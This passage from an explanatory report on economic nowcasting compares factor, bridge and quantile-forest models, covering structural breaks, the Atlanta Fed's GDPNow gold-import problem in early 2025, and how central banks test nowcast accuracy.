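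This kind of model depends on fixed accounting links. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the figures for consumer spending, investment and inventories already include foreign goods. The subtraction works in a nowcast only if the monthly trade figures cover the same goods as the GDP accounts. The trade figures include gold bars held as an investment, but the GDP accounts do not. When imports of these bars surged in early 2025, the link failed and the Atlanta Fed changed its model, as Higgins explains in *The Switch*.

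The ECB's main model for GDP starts from what firms produce instead of what buyers spend. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, give its central equation, which in words is:

GDP growth = constant + b₁ × industry + b₂ × services + b₃ × construction + error

For each of the three sectors, the model uses growth in value added, which is the value of the sector's output less the goods and services it used up. Official figures for the sectors come too late, so the ECB predicts each one twice, once with a small factor model and once with a vector autoregression (VAR), in which every series depends on past values of all the others. Both models let the size of errors change over time. The ECB then combines the two ranges for GDP growth and reports the median.

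The previous version also had equations that predicted GDP directly from surveys of firms. The ECB dropped them and added more official data on services, because the link between surveys and activity had become weaker and less stable.

Bańbura and colleagues argue that bridge equations on their own can't identify the "news" in a data release, meaning the part the model didn't predict, because they do not predict the indicators jointly. The ECB gets round this by using factor models and VARs for the sectors, which let its staff break down revisions to the nowcast. In mid-August and mid-October 2025, for example, weak industrial production lowered the nowcast for the third quarter. The upward revision of 16 September came mostly from changes to older industrial figures.

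### The quantile regression forest

A factor model is linear, so if an extra point of wage growth adds 0.3 points to inflation when inflation is 1%, it also adds 0.3 points when inflation is 6%. A quantile regression forest allows the effect to vary. *Density forecasts of inflation*, by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, describes the version that the ECB uses for inflation.

The method begins with a decision tree, which sorts past months into groups. It might split them by whether firms expected to raise prices by more than usual, and then split each group by whether wages were growing faster than 3%. At each step the software picks the split that best separates high-inflation months from low-inflation months, and each final group, or leaf, must contain at least ten months. The software then finds the leaf that matches present conditions and bases its prediction on inflation in those months.

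Suppose the matching leaf contains ten months, with inflation of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.4%. The median is 2.15%, but the highest value is 1.25 points above it and the lowest only 0.35 below. The tree gives both a central estimate and a sign that large surprises are more likely to be upward. The worked update, by contrast, assumed equal risks on either side of 2.42%.

A single tree fits the noise in its data too closely, so the ECB grows 500. Each tree uses a random draw of past observations, and the software considers a random third of the indicators at each split. Pooling the results gives the most weight to past months that often land in the same leaf as the current month.

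The forest does not assume constant loadings, but it does assume that current conditions resemble some past ones. Because its central estimate is a middle value among past outcomes, it cannot exceed the highest inflation in its training data. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) state in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* that the model's output depends on the historical experience on which the ECB trained it. A factor model can predict inflation outside the range of its training data, but only by extending the linear relationships it has estimated.

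Economists explain a forest's estimate with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the indicators. Suppose the forest gives 2.0% with no information, 2.3% with wages alone, 2.2% with firms' price plans alone and 2.8% with both. Wages add 0.3 points if they are added first and 0.6 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Price plans add 0.2 or 0.5, so theirs is 0.35. Together the two values equal the 0.8-point rise from 2.0% to 2.8%.

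Eraslan and colleagues compare Shapley values with the news breakdown, but the two can differ. In the example, the contribution of price plans rises from 0.2 to 0.35 points when the wage figure arrives, although firms have reported nothing new. Bańbura and colleagues raised the same objection to an older way of measuring contributions, and preferred the news breakdown for explaining revisions. Shapley values are better suited to explaining the level of an estimate.

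### Choosing between them

| Model | What it takes as given | How staff can explain a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | Constant loadings; in the basic version, also stable error sizes and normal shocks | The news in each release, multiplied by its weight |
| Bridge model | Fixed accounting links, and a stable relationship between monthly data and each component | Which component moved; also news, if the auxiliary models allow it |
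| Quantile regression forest | A future that resembles some part of the training data | Shapley values, which can shift for an indicator with no new data |

Accuracy rarely gives a clear reason to choose between the forest and linear models. Lenza and colleagues compared the forest with a combination of 500 linear models, using a score that measures how well the predicted range of outcomes matched what happened (lower is better). For overall inflation three months ahead, the forest scored 0.29 and the linear models 0.28. A year ahead, the scores were 0.93 and 0.88. For core inflation a year ahead, the forest did slightly better, with 0.37 against 0.39. In the ECB's tests on GDP from 2022 to mid-2025, the forest did worse than the bridge model early in the quarter and better near the end. Over a longer period starting in 2017, it did slightly worse.

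The factor model is therefore the best choice when a committee will ask why the estimate changed since last week, and it most easily handles data that arrive at irregular times. A bridge model suits a committee that wants to know whether consumers, builders or foreign trade are behind a change in growth. The forest is most useful for judging how far inflation might differ from the main forecast, and in which direction. The ECB uses it this way, alongside its other models.

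Comparing two models is a weaker check than it seems when they share data. The ECB's forest estimates for the third quarter of 2025 were close to the bridge model's throughout, but both models use industrial production, trade figures and surveys, so a fault in those data would push both estimates in the same direction.

Scraped prices pose another problem because their history is short. The food prices that Gautier and Prades studied cover 33 months. A forest trained on those months alone could have no more than three leaves of ten observations per tree, too few for the method to work well. A factor model can use a series that starts late, but it must still estimate the series' error size from those 33 months. If the estimate is 0.4, the true value could easily lie between 0.3 and 0.5, even if nothing about shops or shoppers has changed. In the worked update, the weight on the scraped index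 could then range from 0.26 to 0.50, and the new nowcast from 2.36% to 2.50%.

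## Checking whether past relationships still hold

A nowcasting model weights each indicator by how well it has worked in the past. A structural break is a lasting change in the relationship between an indicator and the figure it helps estimate. After a break, the model keeps using the old weight until an economist changes it or enough new data arrive to shift it.

### What a break does to a nowcast

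In the worked update, the inflation nowcast was 2.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3. A scraped-price index with an error size of 0.4 pointed to 2.8%, received a weight of 0.36 and moved the nowcast to 2.42%. Suppose the retailers behind the index have since changed how they price online, and its errors now have a standard deviation of 1.0. The right calculation is:

Weight = 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 1.0²) = 0.09 ÷ 1.09 = 0.08

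New nowcast = 2.2 + 0.08 × (2.8 − 2.2) = 2.25

The old weight therefore puts the nowcast 0.17 points too high. The model's standard deviation is also still 0.24, when the true figure is now about 0.41. Without the index, the true standard deviation would be 0.30, so the index, which used to improve the nowcast, now makes it worse.

Economists can re-estimate the error size, but the estimate depends on how much history they use. The table assumes the break happened six months ago. Its last column shows the drawback of a short history, which is how far the weight could stray by chance if there had been no break and the right weight were still 0.36.

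| Data used | Estimated error size (truly 1.0) | Weight (should be 0.08) | Nowcast (should be 2.25%) | Likely range of weights with no break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 years | 0.43 | 0.33 | 2.40% | 0.32–0.41 |
| Last 5 years | 0.49 | 0.27 | 2.36% | 0.29–0.46 |
| Last 12 months | 0.76 | 0.13 | 2.28% | 0.22–0.61 |
| Last 6 months | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.25% | 0.18–0.76 |

The six-month sample gives the right answer, but only an economist who already knew the date of the break would choose it.

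A break can also push all the errors in one direction. If new online shops end their introductory discounts, online inflation may run above in-store inflation for a year. If the online index is then 0.5 points too high and has a weight of 0.36 in the nowcast, the nowcast is 0.18 points too high every month.

### When policy changes the relationship

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists measure in past data depend on the policies of the time. People take policy into account when they set prices, ask for pay rises or decide what to buy. If the policy changes, their behaviour changes, and a model estimated under the old policy wrongly predicts the effects of the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

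Suppose a central bank has often let bursts of inflation persist. Firms expect each burst to last, so they raise their own prices, and 80% of any surprise in inflation carries over to the next month. About half of a one-point surprise therefore remains after three months. Then the bank convinces firms that it will bring inflation down quickly, and the share that carries over falls to 40%. After three months, about 0.06 points remain. A model estimated on the earlier years would overpredict inflation at that point by about 0.45 points, even though it fitted those years well.

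Lucas was criticising models that economists used to compare policies. His criticism applies less directly to a nowcast, which estimates current conditions, because today's rate decision can hardly alter this month's inflation. But nowcasters estimate their weights on data that may span decades, during which policy changed. Lenza and colleagues cite several studies in which inflation relates differently to its causes when it is high and when it is low. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to monetary policy, since many changes in how a central bank behaves are small compared with the ordinary noise in the data.

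Some policies quickly change the relationships that nowcasts rely on. A cap on fuel prices breaks the link between oil and pump prices on the day it starts. The threat of a tariff can change why firms import, as it did in the United States in early 2025. In these cases, economists can look for problems before the nowcasts go wrong by asking why each indicator used to move with the official figure and whether the new policy removes that reason.

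### What the pandemic did to the models

A few extreme months can distort a model even if the old relationships return afterwards. Suppose an economist has 60 ordinary months in which an indicator typically moves by one unit, and growth moves by half a point for each unit. In the next month, the indicator falls by 20 units and growth by 40 points. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, in effect weights each month by the square of the indicator's movement, so the extreme month gets a weight of 400, compared with 60 for all the other months combined. The estimated effect of one unit rises from 0.5 to 1.8 points, and later nowcasts react to the indicator more than three times as strongly as they should.

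Data like these led the New York Fed to suspend its nowcast from 2021 to 2023. Before the relaunch, its economists used the rebuilt model to reconstruct the weekly estimates it would have produced in 2020. According to Almuzara and colleagues, the estimate for the second quarter fell from 1.4% to −2.2% on 3 April and to −16.4% two weeks later, after two surveys of manufacturers. In early May, when the April figures showed a loss of about 20 million jobs, it reached −143.1%. Output cannot fall by more than 100%, but a linear model can still produce such an estimate. The final estimate was −36.6%, and the first official figure was −32.9%. The estimate for the third quarter began at −54.1%, reached +51.0% on 2 July and ended at 24.9%, compared with an official figure of 33.1%.

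Liberty Street Economics points out that the probability bands stayed fairly tight through these swings, but they were far too narrow. At the end of each quarter, the 68% band was less than 3 points wide, while the nowcasts missed the first official figures by 3.7 and 8.2 points.

The errors stayed large after 2020. From 2006 to 2019, the final reconstructed nowcasts had a typical error (RMSE) of about 1.1 percentage points against the first official estimate, compared with about 2.8 from late 2020 to early 2023. Nearly 40% of the squared error in the later period came from the first quarter of 2022, when the model estimated 4.1% and the official figure was −1.4%.

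The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model lost less accuracy. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) reports that the average error of its final estimate rose from 0.51 points in 2014–19 to 0.65 from 2021 to early 2025. But estimates made 20 days before the official release have since been only about as accurate as estimates made 80 days before it used to be.

### Remedies and their costs

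The simplest remedies are to drop the extreme months, or to freeze the model's weights at their 2019 values and keep feeding in new data. In the 60-month example, dropping the extreme month brings the estimated effect back to 0.5, and counting it at a hundredth of its normal weight gives 0.59. But a model estimated without the worst months will understate how bad things can get. Someone also has to decide which months are extreme while they are happening, and whether the economy will return to its earlier patterns. If it does not, frozen weights preserve relationships that no longer exist.

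The New York Fed's economists kept the extreme months and added a "COVID" factor to capture the movements many series shared from March to September 2020. Nobody in May 2020 could have known that the factor should end in September, so this part of the reconstruction benefits from hindsight. The same approach will help in the next upheaval only if somebody adds a new factor in time.

A more general approach lets volatility change over time. In the New York Fed's model, the volatility of each error this month is last month's plus a random change, so high volatility fades gradually. This suits a long period of turbulence. After a single freak month, though, the model would give that series too little weight for months, so the bank's economists also allow for one-off outliers. When the first big surprise arrives, the model cannot reliably distinguish a freak month from the start of a turbulent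 year. The nowcast changes again once later data settle the question.

Another option is to assume heavier-tailed errors, which make very large values rare but not practically impossible. Under the normal distribution, an error five times the usual size should occur about once in 1.7 million months. Under a common heavy-tailed alternative, the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, it should occur about once in 130 months, or eleven years. Hong (2026), in *How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?*, compares this approach with the New York Fed's one-off outliers.

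The drawback of heavy-tailed errors appears if the scraped index in the worked update suddenly reads 6%. With normal errors, the nowcast jumps from 2.2% to 3.57%. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises only to about 2.3%, because the model gives little weight to the reading as a probable fluke. The smaller rise is better if a website changed its layout, but worse if inflation really has risen sharply.

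None of this helps when an indicator's meaning changes. In the reconstruction for the last quarter of 2008, import prices came in lower than the New York Fed's model predicted. The model treated this as a sign of stronger growth, and the nowcast rose to 2.7% on 10 October, less than four weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. Prices were probably falling because global demand was collapsing. The first official growth figure was −3.8%, later revised to −6.3%.

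Time-varying coefficients are meant to handle relationships that change, by letting an indicator's loading drift or even change sign. The New York Fed's new model keeps its loadings fixed. One reason for caution about letting them vary is the number of unknowns. The Central Bank of Ireland's model has 47 series and about 256 months of data. With a single fixed loading per series, there would be 47 loadings to estimate, but if every loading could change every month, there would be about 12,000. Economists handle this by assuming that loadings drift slowly, and the results then depend heavily on that assumption. If the assumed drift is too slow, the model adjusts late to a break, and if it is too fast, the loadings change in response to noise.

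Economists can also use shorter samples, with the drawback shown in the table above. The New York Fed instead switched from a model that used only the latest 15 years of data to one that uses everything since 1985, because its economists wanted to include more recessions and recoveries. A sample ending in 2019 contains one American recession if it covers 15 years and three if it starts in 1985.

The rebuilt model's results do not yet prove that the remedies work. Before the pandemic, it was slightly more accurate than the old model just before the official release, with a mean squared error of 1.3 against 1.5, and slightly less accurate a month earlier. Almuzara and colleagues give no results for the old model after 2020, so their comparison shows that the added features do little harm in calm years but not how much they help in bad ones. The New York Fed was still publishing the relaunched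 nowcast in late August 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page.

### Why a forest cannot go beyond its past

The central estimate of a quantile regression forest cannot exceed the highest inflation rate in its training data, and changing the model's weights does not remove that limit.

*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) uses corn yields in Iowa to illustrate the problem. Some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. Yields had also been rising over time, but the random forest could not forecast a yield above the highest in its training data, even when the trend pointed to a record. It did no better than an ordinary linear regression.

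Euro area inflation hardly went above 4% in the two decades before the pandemic, and it reached 10.6% in October 2022. A forest re-estimated during the surge could adjust to the new months, but only slowly. If the matching leaf of a single tree holds ten months, six old ones at 4% or less and four new ones between 6% and 8%, the median is still no higher than 4%. It passes 6% only when six of the ten months are new, and by then the surge is half a year old. The upper end of the tree's range responds sooner. With four new months, the ninth-lowest value is already above 6%. During a surge, therefore, the top of the forest's range is a better warning than its central estimate.

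Lenza and colleagues found that their forest and their linear models both forecast poorly when inflation was high at the end of their sample, even though linear models can predict values outside the past range. The forest had done better than the linear models during the long period of low inflation before the pandemic, when conditions had changed but inflation was still within its past range.

They also compared the forest with the official projections of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks). The two were about equally accurate for overall inflation six months ahead. A year ahead, the forest's typical error was 1.97 points, compared with 1.65 for the official projections. Those figures cover 2002 to 2022, so the surge explains only part of the gap. But unlike the forest, the staff could use their judgement about tax changes or a war.

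One way around this limit is to fit a linear regression first, then use the forest to predict only what the regression leaves unexplained. The combined model can predict new highs, but it shares the regression's weakness when relationships change outside their usual range.

### GDPNow in early 2025

In early 2025, two of the accounting links in the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow failed at the same time, although these links had looked safer than a statistical relationship such as the one between surveys and growth.

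Importers and investors expected new tariffs, so owners of gold moved bars from vaults abroad to the United States, and companies brought in other goods early. Monthly gold imports, normally $1–4 billion, rose to $13.2 billion in December 2024 and $32.6 billion in January. The table shows how GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth, at an annual rate, changed.

| Date | Standard estimate | Gold-adjusted estimate | What had happened |
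|---|---|---|---|
| Week before 28 February | +2.3% | – | – |
| 28 February | −1.5% | – | Early trade figures showed a jump in goods imports in January |
| 3 March | −2.8% | – | Estimates for consumer spending and private investment fell to about zero |
| 28 March | −2.8% | −0.5% | – |
| 1 April | −3.7% | −1.4% | Construction figures and March surveys entered the model |
| 29 April | −2.7% | −1.5% | Final estimates |
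| 30 April | – | – | First official figure: −0.3% |

Gold was the main suspected cause from the start, though it doesn't explain every fall in the nowcast. The Atlanta Fed calculates that gold caused 60% of January's widening in the goods trade deficit. But the drop on 3 March came from spending and investment, according to the bank's commentary quoted in *Nowcast For US Q1 GDP Falls Sharply* (2025). The median of several nowcasts that day was still +1.4%. investingLive (2025) called the −3.7% nowcast of 1 April the low point.

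Economists at the Atlanta Fed could not see the gold in the early trade figures, which put it in a broad group called "industrial supplies and materials". Even the full report on 6 March was confusing. Higgins explains that one official measure of gold imports has never passed $9 billion a month in 35 years because it leaves out bars classified as "finished metal shapes". A second measure, released 90 minutes later, includes them and averaged $29.1 billion a month for January and February. Swiss customs data, which often come out a week or more before the early American trade report, would have given an earlier clue. They showed $17.2 billion of gold going to the United States in January, up from less than $0.4 billion a year before.

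From 6 March the Atlanta Fed published two estimates, one with gold and one without, and the gold-adjusted model became the standard on 30 April. The model no longer uses the industrial-supplies figures in the early report. This keeps another surge in gold imports from distorting the nowcast, but it also makes the nowcast slower to reflect real changes in imports of oil, metals and chemicals.

In *The Atlanta Fed's Nowcast Is Broken (For Now)* (Klein, 2025), the economics writer Matthew Klein argued on 8 March that GDP was not plunging and that the model was using the wrong trade data. He was right about both, but the drag from trade was larger than the 3.7 points he thought staggering. In the official figures, which exclude investment gold, trade took 4.83 points off growth because imports of other goods rose at an annual rate of 50.9%.

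Inventories kept GDP from falling further. If a wholesaler imports $100 million of medicines and stores them, imports take $100 million off GDP and inventories add it back. If the monthly inventory data include only $40 million of the medicines, GDP appears to fall by $60 million although production has not fallen. GDPNow forecast that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, but the official estimate was 2.25 points.

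Adjusting for gold halved the model's error, from 2.4 points to 1.2. The gold-adjusted model underestimated the contribution of inventories by 1.95 points, which is more than its total error, so it must have overestimated the other components by about 0.75 points in total.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, added an adjustment for March to the official inventory figure because it thought the monthly data had missed some of the imported goods. Higgins cites an estimate in the *Wall Street Journal* that this added 1.2 points to growth. Without it, the official growth figure would have been about −1.5%, the same as the gold-adjusted nowcast. The match was partly luck, since the other errors had to cancel, but the nowcast was a reasonable summary of incomplete monthly data.

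The Lucas critique applies to nowcasts because a policy change can alter the relationships they rely on. Imports usually rise because Americans are buying more, and the monthly data usually track where the goods go. In early 2025, firms were importing because of a policy that had not yet taken effect, and faster than the inventory surveys could record.

### Whether anyone acted on it

Traders reacted to the estimate of 28 February. The two-year Treasury yield slipped from 4.04% to 3.99% shortly after its release, according to *Stock Market Update* (2025), though news about tariff talks was also moving prices.

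The Fed did not treat the estimate as a sign of recession when it held its interest rate at 4.25–4.5% on 19 March. According to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025), its staff thought GDP was still growing at a solid, if somewhat slower, pace, and noted reports that importers were stocking up ahead of tariffs. The staff lowered their growth forecast, partly because of weaker-than-expected spending data, some of which had also pulled GDPNow down on 3 March. At the Fed's press conference, Powell described the hard data as pretty solid.

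The Atlanta Fed's model pointed to a shrinking economy, which would normally be a reason for more rate cuts. But Raphael Bostic, the bank's president at the time, reduced the number of cuts he expected in 2025 from two to one, citing uncertainty, as the Atlanta Fed (2025) reported on 25 March.

Fed staff also doubted the official figure of −0.3%. The May *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025) record their view that measurement problems had probably affected it, because some imports had not shown up in the data on inventories or spending. The staff pointed instead to purchases by households and private investors, which had grown about as fast as in 2024. The US Treasury (2025) gave a similar account. The nowcast did little harm because the staff had their own projection, knew about the rush to import and could look at a part of GDP that the rush did not distort.

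### An indicator that was never there

A model can also fail because it omits a variable that did not matter in the past. The Central Bank of Ireland compared its inflation nowcasts with those of the financial-data company Bloomberg. The figures are typical errors in percentage points, and those for 2026 run to late April.

| Year | Irish model | Bloomberg model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
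| 2023 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2025 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 2026 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The two models had similar errors in every year except 2023, when the Irish model's RMSE was 0.55, about twice the other's 0.26. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the Irish model would miss by more than half a point in over a third of readings, and the other in about one in 18.

The Irish economists' explanation is that their model lacks demand data. Bloomberg's model includes labour-market indicators, and the economists cite research that attributes much of 2023's inflation to strong spending and tight labour markets.

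An invented example shows how the gap could arise. Suppose one unit of cost pressure adds 0.5 points to inflation, one unit of demand also adds 0.5, and in the past demand rose by 0.6 units whenever costs rose by one. A model that includes only costs will estimate their effect at 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.8 points. If cheaper energy then lowers costs by one unit and demand does not change, inflation falls by 0.5 points but the model predicts a fall of 0.8. The error looks like a structural break, although neither effect has changed. Allowing for changing volatility would lower the weight on costs, but the right fix is to add a measure of demand.

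The evidence for the demand explanation is suggestive at best. The Irish economists call it one potential explanation. Another is that Bloomberg's method may restrain its estimates better when inflation swings widely, as it did in 2023 when the energy price jumps of 2022 dropped out of the twelve-month comparison. The economists suggest further work testing the model with and without demand data, which would separate the two explanations. The comparison with Bloomberg also gives the Irish model a slight advantage, because it used final data while Bloomberg's nowcasts came out in real time.

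### Signs of a break

A run of nowcast errors in the same direction is one warning that a past relationship may have broken. If a nowcast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that six given months in a row all miss in the same direction is about 3%. But over five years, the chance of at least one such run by luck is roughly 60%, so a run is a reason to look for a cause, not proof of a break. Weekly nowcasts of the same month share most of their data and tend to miss together, so the economist should count one error per month.

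This check can also fail to detect large errors that keep changing sign. The New York Fed's reconstructed nowcasts after the pandemic were much too low in late 2021, too high in the first half of 2022 and too low again in the second half. Economists therefore need to watch the size of the errors as well. The Irish economists build their uncertainty bands from the model's actual errors over the previous three years, so the bands can be lopsided when most of those errors are in one direction. These bands widen only after the errors have begun, and they stay wide for up to three years.

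A widening gap between models can give a warning before any official figure appears. In mid-April 2025, the Atlanta Fed's gold-adjusted estimate was −0.1%, while the New York Fed's nowcast was about 2.6%. The gap was a sign that something unusual was happening, but it didn't reveal which model was wrong. The official figure, −0.3%, was far closer to the Atlanta estimate.

Disagreement among human forecasters works in a similar way. Higgins measured the gap between the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts in Blue Chip, a monthly survey of professional forecasters. He estimated that GDPNow's errors 80 days ahead would be 0.92 points larger at the spring 2025 level of disagreement than at the 2014–19 average. A central bank could use such an estimate to widen its bands before a nowcast goes wrong.

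The third thing to watch for is an indicator moving outside its past range. January's gold imports were at least eight times a normal month's, and an automatic check on the detailed trade data would have flagged them. But in a model the size of the Irish one, even if every series were steady, one of them would set a new record high or low by chance about once every three months. Records in several related series at once are a stronger warning, for example when energy prices, freight costs and firms' price plans all leave their usual ranges.

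Economists can run the same check on the model's output. Higgins compared GDPNow's estimate for goods production with factory output, since the two had a correlation of 0.76 from 1972 to 2024. The standard model's estimate fell well outside the range expected from this relationship, and the gold-adjusted estimate was just inside the lower end. Before the official figure came out, he concluded that even the gold-adjusted estimate might be a little too pessimistic.

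## Testing a nowcast before relying on it

Warning signs such as a run of one-sided errors appear only after a nowcast is in use. Before that, economists can run the model on past months and compare its estimates with the figures statisticians later published. The model's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

### What to compare the nowcast with

Official figures are revised, so the economist has to choose which version to test a nowcast against. The first estimate of American GDP growth for the last quarter of 2008 was −3.8%, and the revised one was −6.3%. A nowcast of −6.0% would have missed the first by 2.2 points and the revised one by 0.3. Traders care most about the first figure, because it moves prices on the day. A committee that wants to know how weak the economy is should care more about the revised one, although it may have to wait years for it.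 An economist can test against both, and should be wary if one model does better against the first figure and another does better against the revised one.

The choice between first-published and revised figures usually matters less for consumer prices. In *Improving disaggregated short-term food inflation forecasts with webscraped data*, Beer, Ferstl and Graf (2026) tested forecasts using online food prices at Austria's central bank. They found that statisticians had revised 737 of 13,970 figures in 130 detailed food indices, and only 238 of those by more than 1%. They used the first published figures because those are all a forecaster has on the day.

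The nowcast also needs a benchmark. Sophisticated models of inflation often fail to improve on a simple rule based on past inflation. One such rule predicts that this month's price rise will equal the average monthly rise over the past year, adjusted for the season. A random walk predicts the same seasonally adjusted rise as last month. A SARIMA model combines past values, past forecast errors and seasonal patterns, with weights estimated from the data.

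Beer and colleagues used the monthly change in their scraped index directly as the estimate of the official change in food and non-alcoholic drink prices. From January 2021 to December 2024, the estimate's typical error (RMSE) was 0.85 percentage points. The table compares this error with those of four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical error, points | How much smaller the scraped index's error was |
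|---|---|---|
| Seasonal random walk | 1.44 | 41% |
| Average of the past 12 months, with season | 1.04 | 18% |
| SARIMA | 0.97 | 12% |
| Best single model fitted to the 130 detailed indices and added up | 0.95 | 10% |

An economist could truthfully describe the same nowcast as 41% better than a random walk or 10% better than the other models. The 10% figure is fairer, because nobody who had the other models would choose the random walk.

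A gap between two models' typical errors may also be due to chance. The usual check, the Diebold–Mariano test, takes the difference between the models' squared errors in each month and compares the average difference with how much it varies. In Austria the random walk's error was 68% larger than the scraped index's, and SARIMA's was 14% larger. Only the SARIMA gap was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level, because the random walk's disadvantage varied much more from month to month.

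The most important benchmark for a committee is its staff's judgement, because it will rely on its staff if it doesn't rely on the model. The comparison is fair only if the staff and the model produce their estimates on the same day from the same data. The Reserve Bank of Australia's staff beat its wage model overall, for example, but they had about a month longer.

### Using only what was known at the time

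Many published tests are pseudo real-time tests. The economist gives the model no figure before its publication date, but uses the values in today's database, which include later revisions.

Testing a nowcast on revised data can understate its error. Suppose that, before any monthly data arrive, a nowcast of GDP growth has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A monthly indicator, once revised, tracks growth with an error of 0.3. The updating formula gives the indicator a weight of 0.64, and the nowcast's typical error in a test on revised data is 0.24 points. But only the first version of the indicator is available on the day of the nowcast, and it contains an additional error of 0.4 that statisticians later correct. Its total error is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. With the weight still at 0.64, the nowcast's typical error in use is 0.35 points, almost 50% larger than in the test.

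The revised data make the model look more accurate than it is and produce the wrong weight. If an economist had estimated the weight on the original vintages, it would have been 0.39, and the nowcast's typical error would have been 0.31.

Web prices have an advantage in testing because a price scraped on 3 March 2022 is never revised. The index built from them can still contain hindsight. If an economist sorts the products of 2021 with rules written in 2024, the test shows how the index would have done with a classification that did not yet exist. Some index formulas also change earlier figures when new data arrive. Beer and colleagues used one that compares every pair of months in a 13-month window, but they linked successive windows in a way that leaves published months unchanged.

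Hindsight can also bias a test through the choice of settings, as when researchers try many versions of an index and report the best. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, avoided much of this by re-choosing each model's settings as they moved through the sample, using only past data. They tuned the benchmarks the same way, because a carefully tuned model will often beat a poorly tuned one just because of the tuning.

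### Errors by period, and ranges that hold

A single RMSE for the whole sample can hide large differences in accuracy between periods. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* reports errors for the bank's core model when forecasting inflation a year ahead. The RMSE was 5.48 percentage points over the 19 quarters from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2024. It was 0.79 while inflation was stable, 8.41 in the eight quarters of high inflation and 0.50 as inflation returned to target. Because RMSE squares the errors, those eight quarters account for about 99% of the total squared error, so ranking models by the overall RMSE in effect ranks them on the surge alone.

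The economist should also check the stated ranges. Over 20 quarters, a 68% band should contain the official figure 13 or 14 times, but chance often produces 11 or 16 hits. Nine or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time if the band were right, so even five years of data can expose only bad failures. The timing of the misses also matters. A band that holds for 14 calm quarters and fails in the next six has about the right average coverage, but is useless in the quarters when the committee most needs it.

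Some accuracy claims are less strict than they sound. The Czech National Bank's *Jak přesně vidí náš palantír?* reports that more than nine in ten of the bank's short-term inflation predictions missed by less than one percentage point. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, a nine-in-ten rate corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 points. With a 2% target, an error of that size is the difference between inflation being on target and well above it.

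### Trials with online and household purchase data

Most trials of detailed price data have covered food, and Beer and colleagues summarise several. In Poland, Macias and colleagues (2023) used prices that the central bank began collecting from websites in 2009. Using the online price change as the estimate of inflation in food and non-alcoholic drinks cut the error by about 29% compared with a seasonal model of past inflation. Adding online prices to such a model could cut the error further, and the benefit appeared within a few months of collection. In Turkey, Soybilgen and colleagues (2023) built 132 detailed food indices from retailers' websites and used them to estimate food and overall inflation well before the official release.

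Beck and colleagues (2023) found that German household scanner data, in which families record what they buy and how much they pay, improved the nowcast within the first week of the month.

Aparicio and Bertolotto (2020) ran the main test for overall inflation. They used online prices from PriceStats, the company that grew out of the Billion Prices Project, to forecast inflation one to three months ahead in several countries. Online prices improved the forecasts significantly, and the results were competitive with surveys of professional forecasters. But the study was published before the inflation surge of 2021–23, so the best evidence on overall inflation comes from calmer years.

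The Austrian trial covers the whole inflation surge, including January 2023, when food inflation reached 17.0%. It also covers a break in the official index at the start of 2021, when Statistics Austria began using scanner data for food and measured food inflation briefly turned negative. Over this period, the scraped index had almost no average bias (0.04 points), while a simple autoregressive model was off by about 0.3 points on average.

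The results varied by food. For milk, cheese and eggs, every single model's error was at least 35% larger than the scraped index's. For fish, nearly all the models did better than the scraped index. Across the 130 detailed indices, the scraped index had the lowest error in 47, and an average of the scraped index and the models had the lowest in another 37. Some failures were due to small samples, which included only nine products for veal cutlet and five for pork sirloin.

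Those categories are thin partly because the sorting was careful. Beer and colleagues classified products with rules that searched for words in their names and descriptions, and found a category for only 13% of the roughly 149,000 products. They regard accurate, detailed sorting as crucial to a competitive result, although the BIS report on Project Spectrum cited their work in support of rougher sorting.

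Scraping food prices does little to improve the nowcast of overall inflation. Food and non-alcoholic drinks made up 15.5% of the euro area basket in 2025, so a typical error of 0.85 points in food adds about 0.13 points to the error in the monthly change in overall prices, compared with about 0.15 for the best benchmark. The gain is little more than a hundredth of a point, too small for any committee to notice. The stronger case for scraping is that the detail arrives three to six weeks before the official breakdown, so staff can see whether bread or coffee is behind a rise while prices are still rising.

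Another Polish study is relevant to the structural breaks discussed in the last section. Szafranek and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Beer and colleagues, compared the plain online index with models that combined online prices and past patterns. The models were slightly more accurate in fairly stable periods, but their accuracy fell sharply during Covid-19 and the geopolitical shocks that followed, when the plain index did better. That makes sense because the plain index uses no estimated relationship that could break, though it still depends on online and in-store prices moving together.

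### Machine learning against older methods

Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in British data, using the individual price quotes behind the official CPI from 1996 to 2024 to forecast inflation one to 24 months ahead. Because the quotes come from the official survey, they can't provide an early estimate of the current month's inflation, but they do show whether details lost in the total can help predict later inflation.

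Products come and go, so a model can't simply track each one. For each month and each of 11 spending categories, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of prices that had not changed, the average size of the changes, and their distribution, from the largest cuts to the largest rises. They fed these numbers to a gradient-boosting program, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

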